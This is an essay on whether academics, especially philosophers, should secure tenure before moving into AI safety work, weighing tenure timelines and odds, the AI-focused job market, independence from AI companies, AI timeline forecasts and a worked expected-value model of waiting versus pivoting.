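# Whether academics should secure tenure before moving into AI safety work

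## The advice to get tenure first, and how long tenure takes

Academics who want to work on the safety of advanced AI are often told to get tenure first. A young philosopher, for example, should publish on conventional topics and turn to AI only after getting tenure. Critics reply that advanced AI may arrive before then, so anyone who takes the problem seriously should change topic or leave the university now.

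The plainest written version of the advice is one sentence in *Philosophy academia*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The philosopher William MacAskill drafted the review in 2015, and Arden Koehler, then a graduate student at New York University, heavily revised it in 2019. For readers who have a philosophy PhD, or are partway through one, and want to stay in academia, Koehler and MacAskill recommend moving towards socially important research. But if the move seems likely to derail a reader's professional advancement, they write, "it may be advisable to wait until after you have tenure".

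The advice applies only to people whose careers the move would hurt, and readers have to judge for themselves whether they are among them. It covers any research the authors think socially important, including AI and the study of which global problems deserve priority. Most of the review is an argument against entering the profession at all. In a companion post, 80,000 Hours' *I want to make a difference. Should I become a philosopher?*, MacAskill argued that philosophy matters a great deal but that academic philosophy "is in a bad way". He told readers to go in only if they had explored other options and won a place at one of about twelve top departments. Koehler's revision came a year before OpenAI launched the language model GPT-3, so neither author had today's AI systems in mind.

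### Tenure, AI safety work and the two ways to move

AI safety work here means technical, conceptual or policy research that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some of it suits philosophers. For example, one proposal for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than people is to have two of them debate in front of a less informed human judge. Koehler and MacAskill mention the question of which rules would let the judge work out which system is right.

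The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), in *Tenure*, defines a tenured appointment as an indefinite one that a university can end only for cause or in extraordinary circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. Tenure's main purpose is to protect academic freedom, so that professors do not lose their jobs because a company or a government dislikes their findings. New hires first spend several years on probation as assistant professors, a period called the tenure track. Near the end, the university reviews their work and either grants tenure or lets them go. A permanent lectureship in Britain or Australia is a close equivalent. Most American academics have neither tenure nor a route to it. In its survey of tenure practices, the AAUP (2022) reported that 26.5% of appointments in 2019 were tenured and 10.5% were tenure-track, while the rest were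 fixed-term or part-time.

An academic can move into AI safety by switching research topic in the same post, for example from the metaphysics of time, or by resigning to join an AI company or a nonprofit. The advice to wait for tenure applies only to switching topic, and Koehler and MacAskill set no waiting period for people who want to leave. They list AI companies and research groups among the options for someone with a philosophy PhD, but warn that work at a leading AI company could in some cases do harm.

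Changing topic is also less risky than leaving academia. A philosopher who cannot publish work on the new topic can return to the old one, having lost a year or two. Someone who leaves academia after the PhD will find it hard to return, because hiring committees care about recent publications and, according to Koehler and MacAskill, count a "stale" PhD as a bad sign. An agreed leave of absence may reduce this risk.

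### Twelve to nineteen years

80,000 Hours gives a common timeline for a philosopher who gets tenure: 5–7 years in the PhD, 2–3 years in postdocs (short research posts) or other temporary jobs, and 5–9 years on the tenure track. That adds up to 12–19 years from the start of the PhD.

Newer American figures fall in the lower half of that range. The PhD alone took a median of 7.0 years from the start of the programme for people who finished in philosophy and religious studies in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*. The median across all fields was 5.7 years, according to the agency's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

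The gap between the PhD and a tenure-track job looks shorter than 80,000 Hours supposed. Kino Zhao, in *Prestige, Career Paths, and Job Satisfaction Among Recent Philosophy PhDs* (2026), found that philosophers who graduated in 2015 or later and got a tenure-track job took about 1.4 years on average to do so. That average leaves out everyone who is still looking, so it makes the job market look better than it is.

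The University of Michigan ADVANCE Program's *Tenure Outcomes for Assistant Professors by Gender and Race* (2026) covers tenure-track faculty in all subjects hired by the university between 2003 and 2012. Those who won tenure had spent an average of 6.06 years as assistant professors. Nationally, the AAUP found a mean probationary period of 5.7 years, and 82% of institutions let staff extend it for health or family reasons.

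Seven years, 1.4 years and 6.06 years add up to roughly fourteen and a half. The total is imprecise because it combines a median with two averages, and data on philosophers with data on academics in other fields at Michigan. The median age of people receiving doctorates in philosophy and religious studies is 34, so on these figures they would get tenure at about 42.

### The odds of getting there

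Most people who set out on this path don't reach the end of it. 80,000 Hours works out the odds for students at the fifteen top-ranked PhD programmes. About 75% of those who enter complete the degree. Nearly 30% of the graduates go on to a permanent post at a research-focused university, a category that includes tenure-track jobs. Multiplying the two gives

0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 0.22,

or about 22 in every 100 students who get in. Koehler and MacAskill then guess that three-quarters of those professors will do useful research, which brings the figure down to about one in six. (Their main text has "just over 20%", which looks like the number before that last step.) Outside the top programmes the chances drop quickly. Of 133 institutions in the data, 90 placed fewer than a tenth of their graduates at research-focused universities, and 41 placed none.

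The placement figures come from 2012–2016, and the authors call them highly approximate, partly because earlier versions of the database contained errors. Carolyn Dicey Jennings's *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords* (2026) gives newer figures from the same project, Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis. It reports that 40% of people who took philosophy PhDs between 2014 and 2024 have permanent academic jobs. Among the most recent graduates the share is 34%, compared with 30% for the comparable group in the project's 2022 report, so the market has not obviously got worse. The share is far higher at several departments on the 80,000 Hours list: 72% at the University of Southern California, 69% at Rutgers, and 65% at New York University.

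These numbers don't show that the old 30% figure was too low, because Jennings counts every permanent academic job, including those with so much teaching that little time remains for research. Zhao breaks the total down into tenure-track or equivalent jobs, which make up about 32% of employment outcomes, and permanent lectureships, which make up about 9%. Even among graduates of the twenty most prestigious departments who hold tenure-track jobs, fewer than a quarter work in a department that appears in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, the ranking Zhao uses to measure prestige.

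The odds depend on why the person wants tenure. If 75% of entrants finish and 65% of graduates find some kind of permanent academic job, as at New York University, then nearly half of all entrants end up with one. Someone who wants tenure in order to work on AI safety needs a permanent job with time for research, which is much less likely.

Departures for industry have probably not reduced the competition much. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the scale of departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging". Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) calls this nonsense, arguing that there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs and that only "a handful" of people are going. Neither side has a count of how many have left.

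The odds of getting tenure are much better once someone is on the tenure track. Figures for single universities mostly fall between about 65% and 90%, and they vary partly because universities differ in whom they count. *The Tenure Test*, a quiz from the Association of Governing Boards using data from 1994 to 2004, reports that about 90% of the people universities consider for tenure get it. Only 55–60% of those who start on the track do, because many leave before the review. In Physics Today's *When tenure fails*, a professor named Helfand gives a rate of 96% for Columbia, which seems to cover only people who reached the review.

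Of all the assistant professors the University of Michigan hired in 2003–2007, 59% had tenure there within ten years, as did 73% of those hired in 2008–2012. The study, by the university's ADVANCE Program, counts every departure as a failure to get tenure, even when the person left for a better post elsewhere, so the chance of getting tenure somewhere is higher than these rates suggest. But standards may be rising. In the AAUP survey, 39% of large institutions had made their tenure requirements stricter in the previous five years, mostly for research.

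Multiplying the 73% by the 22% gives a student who enters a top philosophy programme roughly a 16% chance of tenure at a research university.

### What waiting means at each stage

Waiting for tenure is a very different decision for a doctoral student than for an assistant professor. The table applies the 80,000 Hours timeline to people who reach each career stage in 2026.

| Position in 2026 | Years to tenure | Tenure in | Hurdles left |
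|---|---|---|---|
| New doctoral student | 12–19 | 2038–2045 | PhD, permanent post, tenure review |
| New postdoc | 7–12 | 2033–2038 | Permanent post, tenure review |
| New tenure-track professor | 5–9 | 2031–2035 | Tenure review |
| Tenured professor | 0 | – | None |

For a doctoral student, waiting for tenure means writing a dissertation on something else and then betting on clearing every hurdle to tenure. Koehler and MacAskill instead suggest finding a thesis topic that is valuable and will also appeal to employers, and they point to ethics and political philosophy, which have more jobs than other subfields. A student who finds such a topic can work on it without waiting for tenure.

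Switching fields is hardest for postdocs. Their next job application may be only months away and depends on publications, so a year spent learning a new field shows up as a gap. But a postdoc who leaves gives up only the chance of a permanent post.

A tenure-track professor knows when the decision will come and has a better than even chance of getting tenure. They also have the most to lose from a bad review. The advice no longer applies to tenured professors, who only have to decide whether to change topic or leave.

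### The argument behind the advice

As a general argument for waiting, the advice needs four premises:

- AI safety work harms a junior academic's career.
- Tenure removes that harm.
- The academic is likely enough to get tenure.
- The work will still matter by then.

There is decent evidence for the harm, at least as of 2019. Koehler and MacAskill observe that philosophy gives more prestige to papers with novel and intellectually impressive theses than to work that applies existing ideas to a practical problem, even when the applied work does more good. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a "parallel universe" in which young AI safety researchers train, find funding and publish their own results in step with the latest AI models. A tenure committee that counts journal articles may well give such work little credit.

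The philosophy job market now gives academics a reason to work on AI before they have tenure. Charles Lassiter, in *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* (2026), searched the advertisements on PhilJobs, the main job board for English-speaking philosophy, for mentions of AI and related terms. The share that mentioned them rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025, and junior posts have made up more than half of these advertisements since 2015. One commenter, who signs as an American adjunct, reverses the tenure-first advice, telling job-seekers to publish something on AI, get hired, and then go back to whatever they prefer.

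Lassiter's search terms cover robotics and machine learning generally, so his figures would count a post in the ethics of medical algorithms as well as one in AI safety. He also estimates that about 11% of the matches are spurious. Nate Meyvis, in *AI and the Job Market for Philosophers* (2026), adds that the share rose between 2023 and 2025 because there were fewer philosophy jobs overall, while the number of AI jobs did not grow. Still, steady demand in a shrinking market helps people who can meet it. A philosopher whose safety work reads as philosophy of AI probably runs much less risk today than the 2019 review implies. The advertisements are less reassuring for someone whose work appears mainly as technical reports online.

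The rates above make the likelihood of tenure look easier to judge than it is. They describe assistant professors in general, most of whom presumably did the kind of work their departments expected. None of the rates measures how far the chance falls for someone who spends half their research time on AI safety, which is what matters for the decision. A high rate can even be a reason not to wait, because if nine in ten people who reach the review pass it, many of them could have taken some risk with their topics and still passed.

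A student who read the philosophy review in 2019, began a PhD that autumn and followed the advice would get tenure between 2031 and 2038. 80,000 Hours itself now publishes a guide titled *How to get into AI safety in three months*. The case for getting tenure first depends on whether professors change direction once they have it, and on whether AI forecasts suggest the work will still matter by then.

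## How much freedom a permanent post gives

Waiting for tenure makes sense only if academics can do little useful work before they get it and still want to do that work afterwards. In advice to others who hoped to do good with a PhD, an MIT graduate student who worked on catastrophic risks from biology wrote that researchers get almost nothing directly useful done until they have tenure. The student warned that by then, years of academic incentives will have changed what they want to do.

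The student had watched this happen in bioengineering. Colleagues would say one project mattered more than another, then put most of their effort into the less important one because it was easier to publish. The student's own most successful paper did little except make biotechnology more powerful, and the student was still unsure whether taking it on had been right. On this account, the pressure gets worse with time, so anyone who plans to start useful work twelve years from now should allow for the chance that they will have lost interest.

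A commenter from computer science disagreed, saying that the vast majority of tenure-track professors in the field at top universities get tenure, perhaps 80%. A typical one could therefore spend part of their time on less popular topics and still pass the review, as long as somebody in the department or the wider field cared about the work. The commenter said that teaching and administration, which continue after tenure, limited professors more than the tenure review did.

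Neither view supports waiting. If the student is right, academics who wait may no longer want to switch when they can. If the computer scientist is right, academics can start part of the work before tenure, and tenure won't free up much time. Waiting for tenure makes sense only if the student is right about the years before tenure but wrong about the years after it.

They could both be right about their own fields. By the student's account, careers in biology depend on papers in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, whereas machine learning researchers can also build a reputation with a widely read preprint or popular open-source software. Philosophy is probably closer to biology, because its hiring committees care a lot about journal articles. Even in computer science, another commenter pointed out, someone whose research strays far enough from what the department wants could be one of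 the few who fail.

Leaving the university doesn't remove bad incentives. A machine learning researcher in the same discussion had worked in finance, industry AI labs and academia, and had found serious problems in all three. Independent researchers have to please funders, who see much less of the work than a PhD supervisor does. The researcher, who also assessed grant applications, expected to spend at most a tenth as much time on each applicant as a supervisor would.

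### What professors do after tenure

The best evidence on whether professors change direction comes from a study of 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. Giorgio Tripodi, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues tracked what each academic published for at least five years before and after tenure. They treated promotion from assistant to associate professor as the moment of tenure, though some universities grant it at a different point. The results appeared in *PNAS*, and Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) summarizes them in plain language.

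Publication rates climbed through the tenure track, peaked just before tenure and then, on average, levelled off. The peak came at the same point however long a professor took to reach tenure, so it isn't simply an effect of age. After tenure, output mostly held steady in biology and medicine, where professors run laboratories, but fell suddenly in fields without laboratories, such as mathematics and business.

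Within five years of getting tenure, about two-thirds of professors had started work on at least one new topic, and about a third had dropped an old one. Their most novel paper almost always came after tenure. But after tenure they wrote fewer papers that ranked among the 5% most cited in their subfield that year, and their single most cited paper usually came before tenure, even after controlling for age. Scientists at US national laboratories and at foreign universities without a tenure system did not show the same pattern.

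This is decent evidence against the MIT student's fear, at least in its strong form, because people who have spent six years chasing publications still try new things. It is much weaker evidence that they make the kind of change that people who advise getting tenure first have in mind. Researchers pick up new topics throughout their careers, so tenure can't explain all of the two-thirds. Twice as many professors started a topic as dropped one, which looks more like adding a sideline than changing one's main work. A new topic can also be close to the old one. The researchers measured novelty and citations, and we can't tell from either whether professors moved to the problems they thought most important. The researchers also say that the patterns don't prove cause and effect.

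The commenter from computer science had not noticed many professors switching after tenure. They thought senior professors' research topics mostly reflect what was fashionable when those professors were students.

The publication peak is also a reason not to wait. Someone who puts off AI safety until after tenure spends their most prolific years on something else, and a philosopher, who has no laboratory to help sustain their output, will probably publish less afterwards. Some will be too tired to start a new field. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Do academics publish less after getting tenured?*, the sociologist Jessica Calarco interprets the findings as explaining why many researchers feel exhausted when they finally get tenure.

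### Time to do the work

Tenured professors can choose their topic, but they may have little time to work on it. The philosopher Richard Chappell writes in *When is Philosophy Worth Funding?* that he had a research project he thought could do a lot of good, but still had to teach three of his usual four courses that year. When he last checked, his university charged about $17,000 to release him from one course. At that price, a full year without teaching would cost about $68,000, if the university allowed it.

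An academic who wants to be released from teaching a course has to find the money to pay the university for it. Grants had paid for some of Chappell's time in earlier years. For the one course he was released from, he used a university prize that he could otherwise have taken as summer salary, topped up by a charitable fund, so he partly paid for the research time himself.

Chappell acknowledges that he is arguing for more funding for people like himself. His project was in general ethical theory, and he thinks funders prefer public outreach or research on a specific problem, such as AI safety. A professor working on AI safety would probably get the money more easily. Research institutes also use much of their funding to buy out the teaching of senior staff. Where the university allows it, a grant can buy an assistant professor the same free term, so this kind of freedom depends more on funders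 than on tenure.

Four courses a year is a fairly light load, and many permanent jobs in philosophy come with far more.

### Whether AI safety still hurts a junior career

Working on safety used to look odd in computer science. Until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to what people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls alignment a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students for it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

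Academics still face some of the old disadvantage. American federal agencies fund little alignment research, so academics who do it depend heavily on a small group of philanthropists. Much of the field also moves too fast for academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Junior professors still have to write these papers to get tenure.

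The market has turned even more sharply in philosophy. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that more than a dozen departments, including those at Purdue and Georgia Tech, advertised tenure-track jobs for people who work on AI in the autumn of 2026. Over 20% of philosophy advertisements mention AI, according to Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads* (2026), up from the 16% that Charles Lassiter found for 2025. Lassiter also found that 2016 was the last full year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones among the AI advertisements.

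Part of the demand comes from students. Cameron Buckner, who holds a chair in the philosophy of AI at the University of Florida, told Palmer that his department easily fills its undergraduate course on ethics, data and technology. Administrators matter at least as much. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the philosophy and classics department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, said that many departments struggle to get any hire approved, so they ask for one in AI, which every university is excited about. His own department had just made its first tenure-track hire in years by doing this.

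Most of these jobs are not AI safety jobs. Baylor University advertises a post in the ethics of technology and AI (*Assistant to Associate Professor, Tenure-Track*, 2026). The University of South Carolina sought an assistant professor in the philosophy of AI (*The Department of Philosophy is hiring in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*). A philosopher who studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves could apply for both, but would compete with people who work on privacy, biased algorithms or machine consciousness. If hired, they would probably have to teach those subjects.

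A few academic posts come much closer. The London School of Economics' new Global Priorities Research Group will focus on philosophical research into the largest challenges from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on a huge scale. The foundation Good Ventures gave $5.3 million to start it, according to *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (Weinberg, 2026). Chappell estimates that one endowed chair at a prestigious university costs $2–5 million, so the grant is generous for one group but would not create many permanent jobs across the profession.

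Philosophers of AI have also lacked respected places to publish and senior colleagues to learn from. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins, says that most of the subject has been marginal within the discipline and that many people working on it have had to figure things out alone. He is the executive editor of a new annual volume and conference that he hopes will change this, as Weinberg describes in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026).

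It is too early to know how tenure committees will treat the people universities are hiring now, because most of these hires will come up for review in the early 2030s. By then, administrators may be excited about something else. Leiter Reports predicts many weak appointments, because so few philosophers have real expertise in AI. The same shortage could make it hard to find qualified people to judge the candidates. Still, a philosopher hired to work on AI has no reason to wait for tenure before doing so, since the department will expect them to publish on it straight away. The first premise of the advice to get tenure first is that AI safety work harms a junior academic's career. This is now true mainly for people whose work fits neither the philosophy of AI nor computer science.

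### Independence from AI companies

Another part of the case for staying at a university doesn't depend on getting tenure first. In 2021 Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, explained why he had chosen a tenure-track post at Cambridge over a job in industry. Apart from his views on timelines, he mostly cited standing and independence.

He argued that a professor at a top university has higher status than a company scientist, and that many academics see employees of big technology companies as sell-outs. He did not trust any company's commitment to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Companies don't support many kinds of outspoken advocacy, and he thought they were unlikely to back policies that threaten their core business. This mattered to him because he thought radical policies and political campaigning alongside critics of big tech would probably be necessary. He also valued the job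 security of tenure. He did not expect his own technical research to make much difference, and hoped to have more effect by teaching students and persuading other researchers and decision-makers.

Job security is the only one of these benefits that requires tenure. An assistant professor already has the status of a university post and can criticise AI companies, although tenure makes this safer, especially at a university that takes money from those companies. Krueger's argument supports taking an academic job, but gives little reason to spend the first six years of it on another subject. His argument also depends on the university's standing. He was willing to move anywhere in the world, but would have reconsidered academia if he could not get into roughly the top hundred institutions. Most philosophers who find permanent jobs will have a smaller platform than those institutions offer.

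Later events have mostly supported him on freedom to speak. OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish and post from about 2022, as they turned to commercial products, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. Researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Buckner is more positive about how companies treat philosophers. He told Palmer that companies have occasionally avoided research on the downsides of their products, but that in most cases they listen to the philosophers they hire and let them lead research.

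In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argue that as professors and students leave for AI companies, society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Both have seen friends and colleagues give up academic posts to join them. If Chandar and Frazier are right, each expert who stays becomes more valuable as others leave.

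However, experts outside the companies may fall behind. Chandar and Frazier acknowledge that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can get. They add that for every day of human labour, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for the median OpenAI researcher. A professor who stays in academia keeps the freedom to criticise AI systems but may know less about them.

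How much a researcher gains from working inside a frontier AI lab depends on the research. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* lists several kinds that benefit greatly from inside access: testing what the newest models can do and whether their safeguards work, building models with deliberate flaws to try out safety techniques on them, and finding ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Research into the internal workings of models also needs more and more computing power. A philosopher working out what it would mean for an AI system to be honest needs much less access and computing power, and a policy researcher may lose more from a company's publication rules than they gain from its computers.

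Universities can't compete with companies on work that needs large amounts of computing power. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, from the Becker Friedman Institute, argues that the cost of data, hardware and cloud computing has shifted the advantage from universities to companies. Matching company salaries wouldn't fix that, and *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, from Schneier on Security, argues that universities shouldn't try. It warns that some universities might seek the money from the same billionaires who back big tech, which would weaken the independence that Krueger valued.

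A job at a company doesn't guarantee access to models, however. Some company employees told Transformer that they have little more access than academics do, so anyone who moves for that reason should ask what the particular job includes.

Rowan Zellers had a more basic worry when he chose between a professorship and OpenAI. Even if he raised the money and built an excellent research group, that would take years, and he wondered whether his kind of research would still have an academic audience by then. He explains in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* that as models grew more expensive, academics were turning to building on top of them instead of studying how to make them. Tenure would not have helped him with this, because a tenured professor with no link to an AI company works with the same public models as a new doctoral student.

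## How AI timelines change the value of waiting

Krueger took his post at Cambridge knowing that the choice depended on timelines, or estimates of when AI will be able to do most of what human experts do. In *AI x-risk reduction*, the 2021 essay explaining his decision, he wrote that academia starts to look like a clear win if such AI is five to ten years away. He agreed with a reader that for someone starting a PhD, the figure was more like ten to fifteen years.

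He planned to work on safety from the start, so spending six years on another subject first makes sense only if AI is further off than his plan required.

Krueger's other argument is more favorable to waiting. He was pessimistic about anyone's chances of preventing a disaster if AI came very soon, and thought people would have more influence if it came later. On that view, an academic should plan for longer timelines, because those are the ones in which the plan can make a difference.

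### Whether later work is worth less

When Krueger posted an update in September 2022, a year into the job, one reader argued that this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. The reader estimated that, if the field kept growing at its rate at the time, the problem might get almost 1,000 times as much total work if AI arrived in twenty years as it would if AI arrived in five, so one more researcher would make much less difference.

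The reader also doubted that short timelines are hopeless enough to cancel this out. Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, doubling the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success whether the field is small or large, so each extra person adds more while the field is small. Someone who disagrees has to be nearly certain that a quick solution is impossible. Overall, the reader guessed that work becomes about ten times less valuable with each decade of delay, though recruiting and training other researchers could make up for some of that loss. A second reader guessed three to five times.

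If the value of safety work falls tenfold per decade, work done after six years on the tenure track is worth about a quarter of what the same work would be worth today. At the second reader's rates, it is worth 38–52%. For a new doctoral student fifteen years from tenure, the figures are about 3% at the tenfold rate and 9–19% at the second reader's rates.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things being equal, people should favour working sooner and focusing on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. He thought the field might be neglecting scenarios in which AI comes soon. He considered these scenarios relatively unlikely, but there would be no time to deal with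 them later.

Early work can also be badly aimed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that a threat's shape is hard to make out from far away, so an hour of work close to it can do more good than an hour long before. He makes exceptions for work that sets a direction, improves the worker's own abilities or brings in more labour later, and education is one of his main examples. Time spent on a PhD or the tenure track can count too, if it builds skills and a reputation that carry over to AI safety, though six years of papers on the metaphysics of time would carry over only in part.

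Some of the growth that Krueger's readers expected has already happened. 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people worldwide worked directly on the risk of losing control of AI in 2022, and believes the number has grown since. Anyone who moves into AI safety now joins a more crowded field and has already lost some of the advantage of being early. How much more they lose by waiting depends on whether the field keeps growing at the same rate.

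### What forecasters expect in late 2026

Counting from today, Krueger's thresholds would be met for someone starting a tenure-track job only if advanced AI arrives no earlier than 2031–2036, and for someone starting a PhD only if it arrives no earlier than 2036–2041. Several prominent forecasts give much earlier dates.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A professor who started on the tenure track this autumn would then be in their second year.

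The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts quickly. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, the earliest forecast among the authors. Someone who commits to a six-year plan should expect the forecasts to change several more times before the plan ends, perhaps toward later dates.

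The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

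METR's public tests also show fast progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original tests. The new tests add much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

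The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That is only one test, but it suggests that a philosopher's contribution may stay useful longer than a programmer's.

The writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark results carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length OpenAI reported and 41 times the length Google reported.

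People who accept the short forecasts still disagree about what comes next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is now much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow that progress.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended tasks, and report that they had AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. They also think the most neglected defence against harm from AI is society's ability to withstand it.

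If Kapoor and colleagues are right, courts, hospitals and governments will still be adapting to AI long after 2027, and an academic who gets tenure in 2032 could still help them. Technical work on the first superhuman systems has an earlier deadline. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours that he expects superintelligence in two to three years. People can now usually judge a model's work and correct its mistakes, but he expects that once models pass human intelligence, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. How long an academic can wait therefore depends on both the kind of safety work they want to do and the forecast they believe.

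Ord is less hurried, telling the same podcast that transformative AI is likely a decade away. He also argues for "broad timelines", meaning taking a wide range of dates seriously. If transformative AI arrives in 2036, a professor who starts on the tenure track now will probably have had tenure for a few years, while a new doctoral student will not have it yet.

A slowdown could have a similar effect. Kokotajlo's group has published a plan in which the United States and China agree to restrain AI and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent making it safe. That work would need many safety researchers, including people who are now assistant professors. But the plan describes what its authors want to happen, so an academic can't count on it.

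### How 80,000 Hours now advises people to plan

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed these choices with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026. In San Francisco in February, he had been shocked to hear people with some of the best forecasting records give a 10% chance that AI research would be automated within the year. Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

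Todd treats those dates as uncertain. He sketches three scenarios, ranging from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a decades-long plateau, and argues that people should weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. A new graduate, unlike a senior government official, mostly can't influence what happens in the next two years, and so has more reason to build skills for the slower scenarios.

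Tenured professors have the most influence now and the least reason to wait. Doctoral students have the strongest reason to invest in themselves, but they would have to wait longest for tenure. They can instead build skills that will be useful for safety work within a few years, whether or not they get tenure.

An adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that the choice depends much more on personal fit. The argument is more convincing for a PhD than for tenure, because a student can write their thesis on AI safety.

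For people who want to move now, the organisation's three-month guide recommends a couple of dozen hours of background reading, followed by tests of fit, side projects, networking and job applications. Matt Beard, the former adviser who wrote it, thinks many "efficient and driven" people can make the move in that time. Todd agrees that it can take as little as a couple of months, but many of the jobs he has in mind are in operations, communications or policy, so an academic who will only accept a research post will probably have a harder search.

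### A worked example

A small model makes it easier to see how much timelines matter. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a successful pivot to AI safety is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. If q is the chance of success, pivoting now has an expected value of q.

The value of waiting depends on whether a newcomer's work will still matter by the time tenure arrives. Let T be the number of years to tenure, and m the median number of years until such work stops mattering, either because AI does it better or because companies and governments have already made the important decisions. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that the work still matters after T years is

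s = 2^(−T/m).

With m = 3, that chance is one half after three years and one quarter after six. Waiting is then worth

f(1 − s) + s[pg + (1 − p)q].

The first part covers the case where time runs out before tenure, so the academic gets credit only for f, the share of their effort they gave to safety in the meantime. The second part covers the case where the work still matters. With probability p they get tenure and do work worth g. Otherwise they pivot late, with the same chance of success q as before.

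In every row below, the academic gives a fifth of their effort to safety before tenure (f = 0.2), and their work after tenure is as valuable as a successful pivot (g = 1).

| Case | T | m | p | Pivot now (q) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assistant professor, short timelines | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| New assistant professor, long timelines | 6 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Assistant professor one year from tenure, short timelines | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
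| New doctoral student, long timelines | 15 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| New assistant professor, short timelines, risky pivot | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

With short timelines, pivoting now is the better bet for the new assistant professor. If they wait, there is a 75% chance that safety work will stop mattering before they get tenure, in which case they will have contributed only what they did part-time. With long timelines, there is a 71% chance that the work will still matter when they get tenure, and waiting becomes the better bet. The two options are equally good when m is about seven years.

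The professor one year from tenure should wait even with short timelines, because their chance of missing the opportunity is only about one in five. With m = 3, waiting is better for anyone within about two and a half years of tenure.

Even long timelines don't make waiting for tenure worthwhile for a doctoral student. The safety work has only a 42% chance of still mattering after fifteen years, and by then the student probably won't have tenure. This estimate uses the 22% chance of getting a permanent research post. The chance of tenure is lower, but using 16% instead hardly changes the result.

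In the last row, pivoting fails seven times in ten, and waiting is slightly better despite the short timelines. The two options break even when q is about 0.37.

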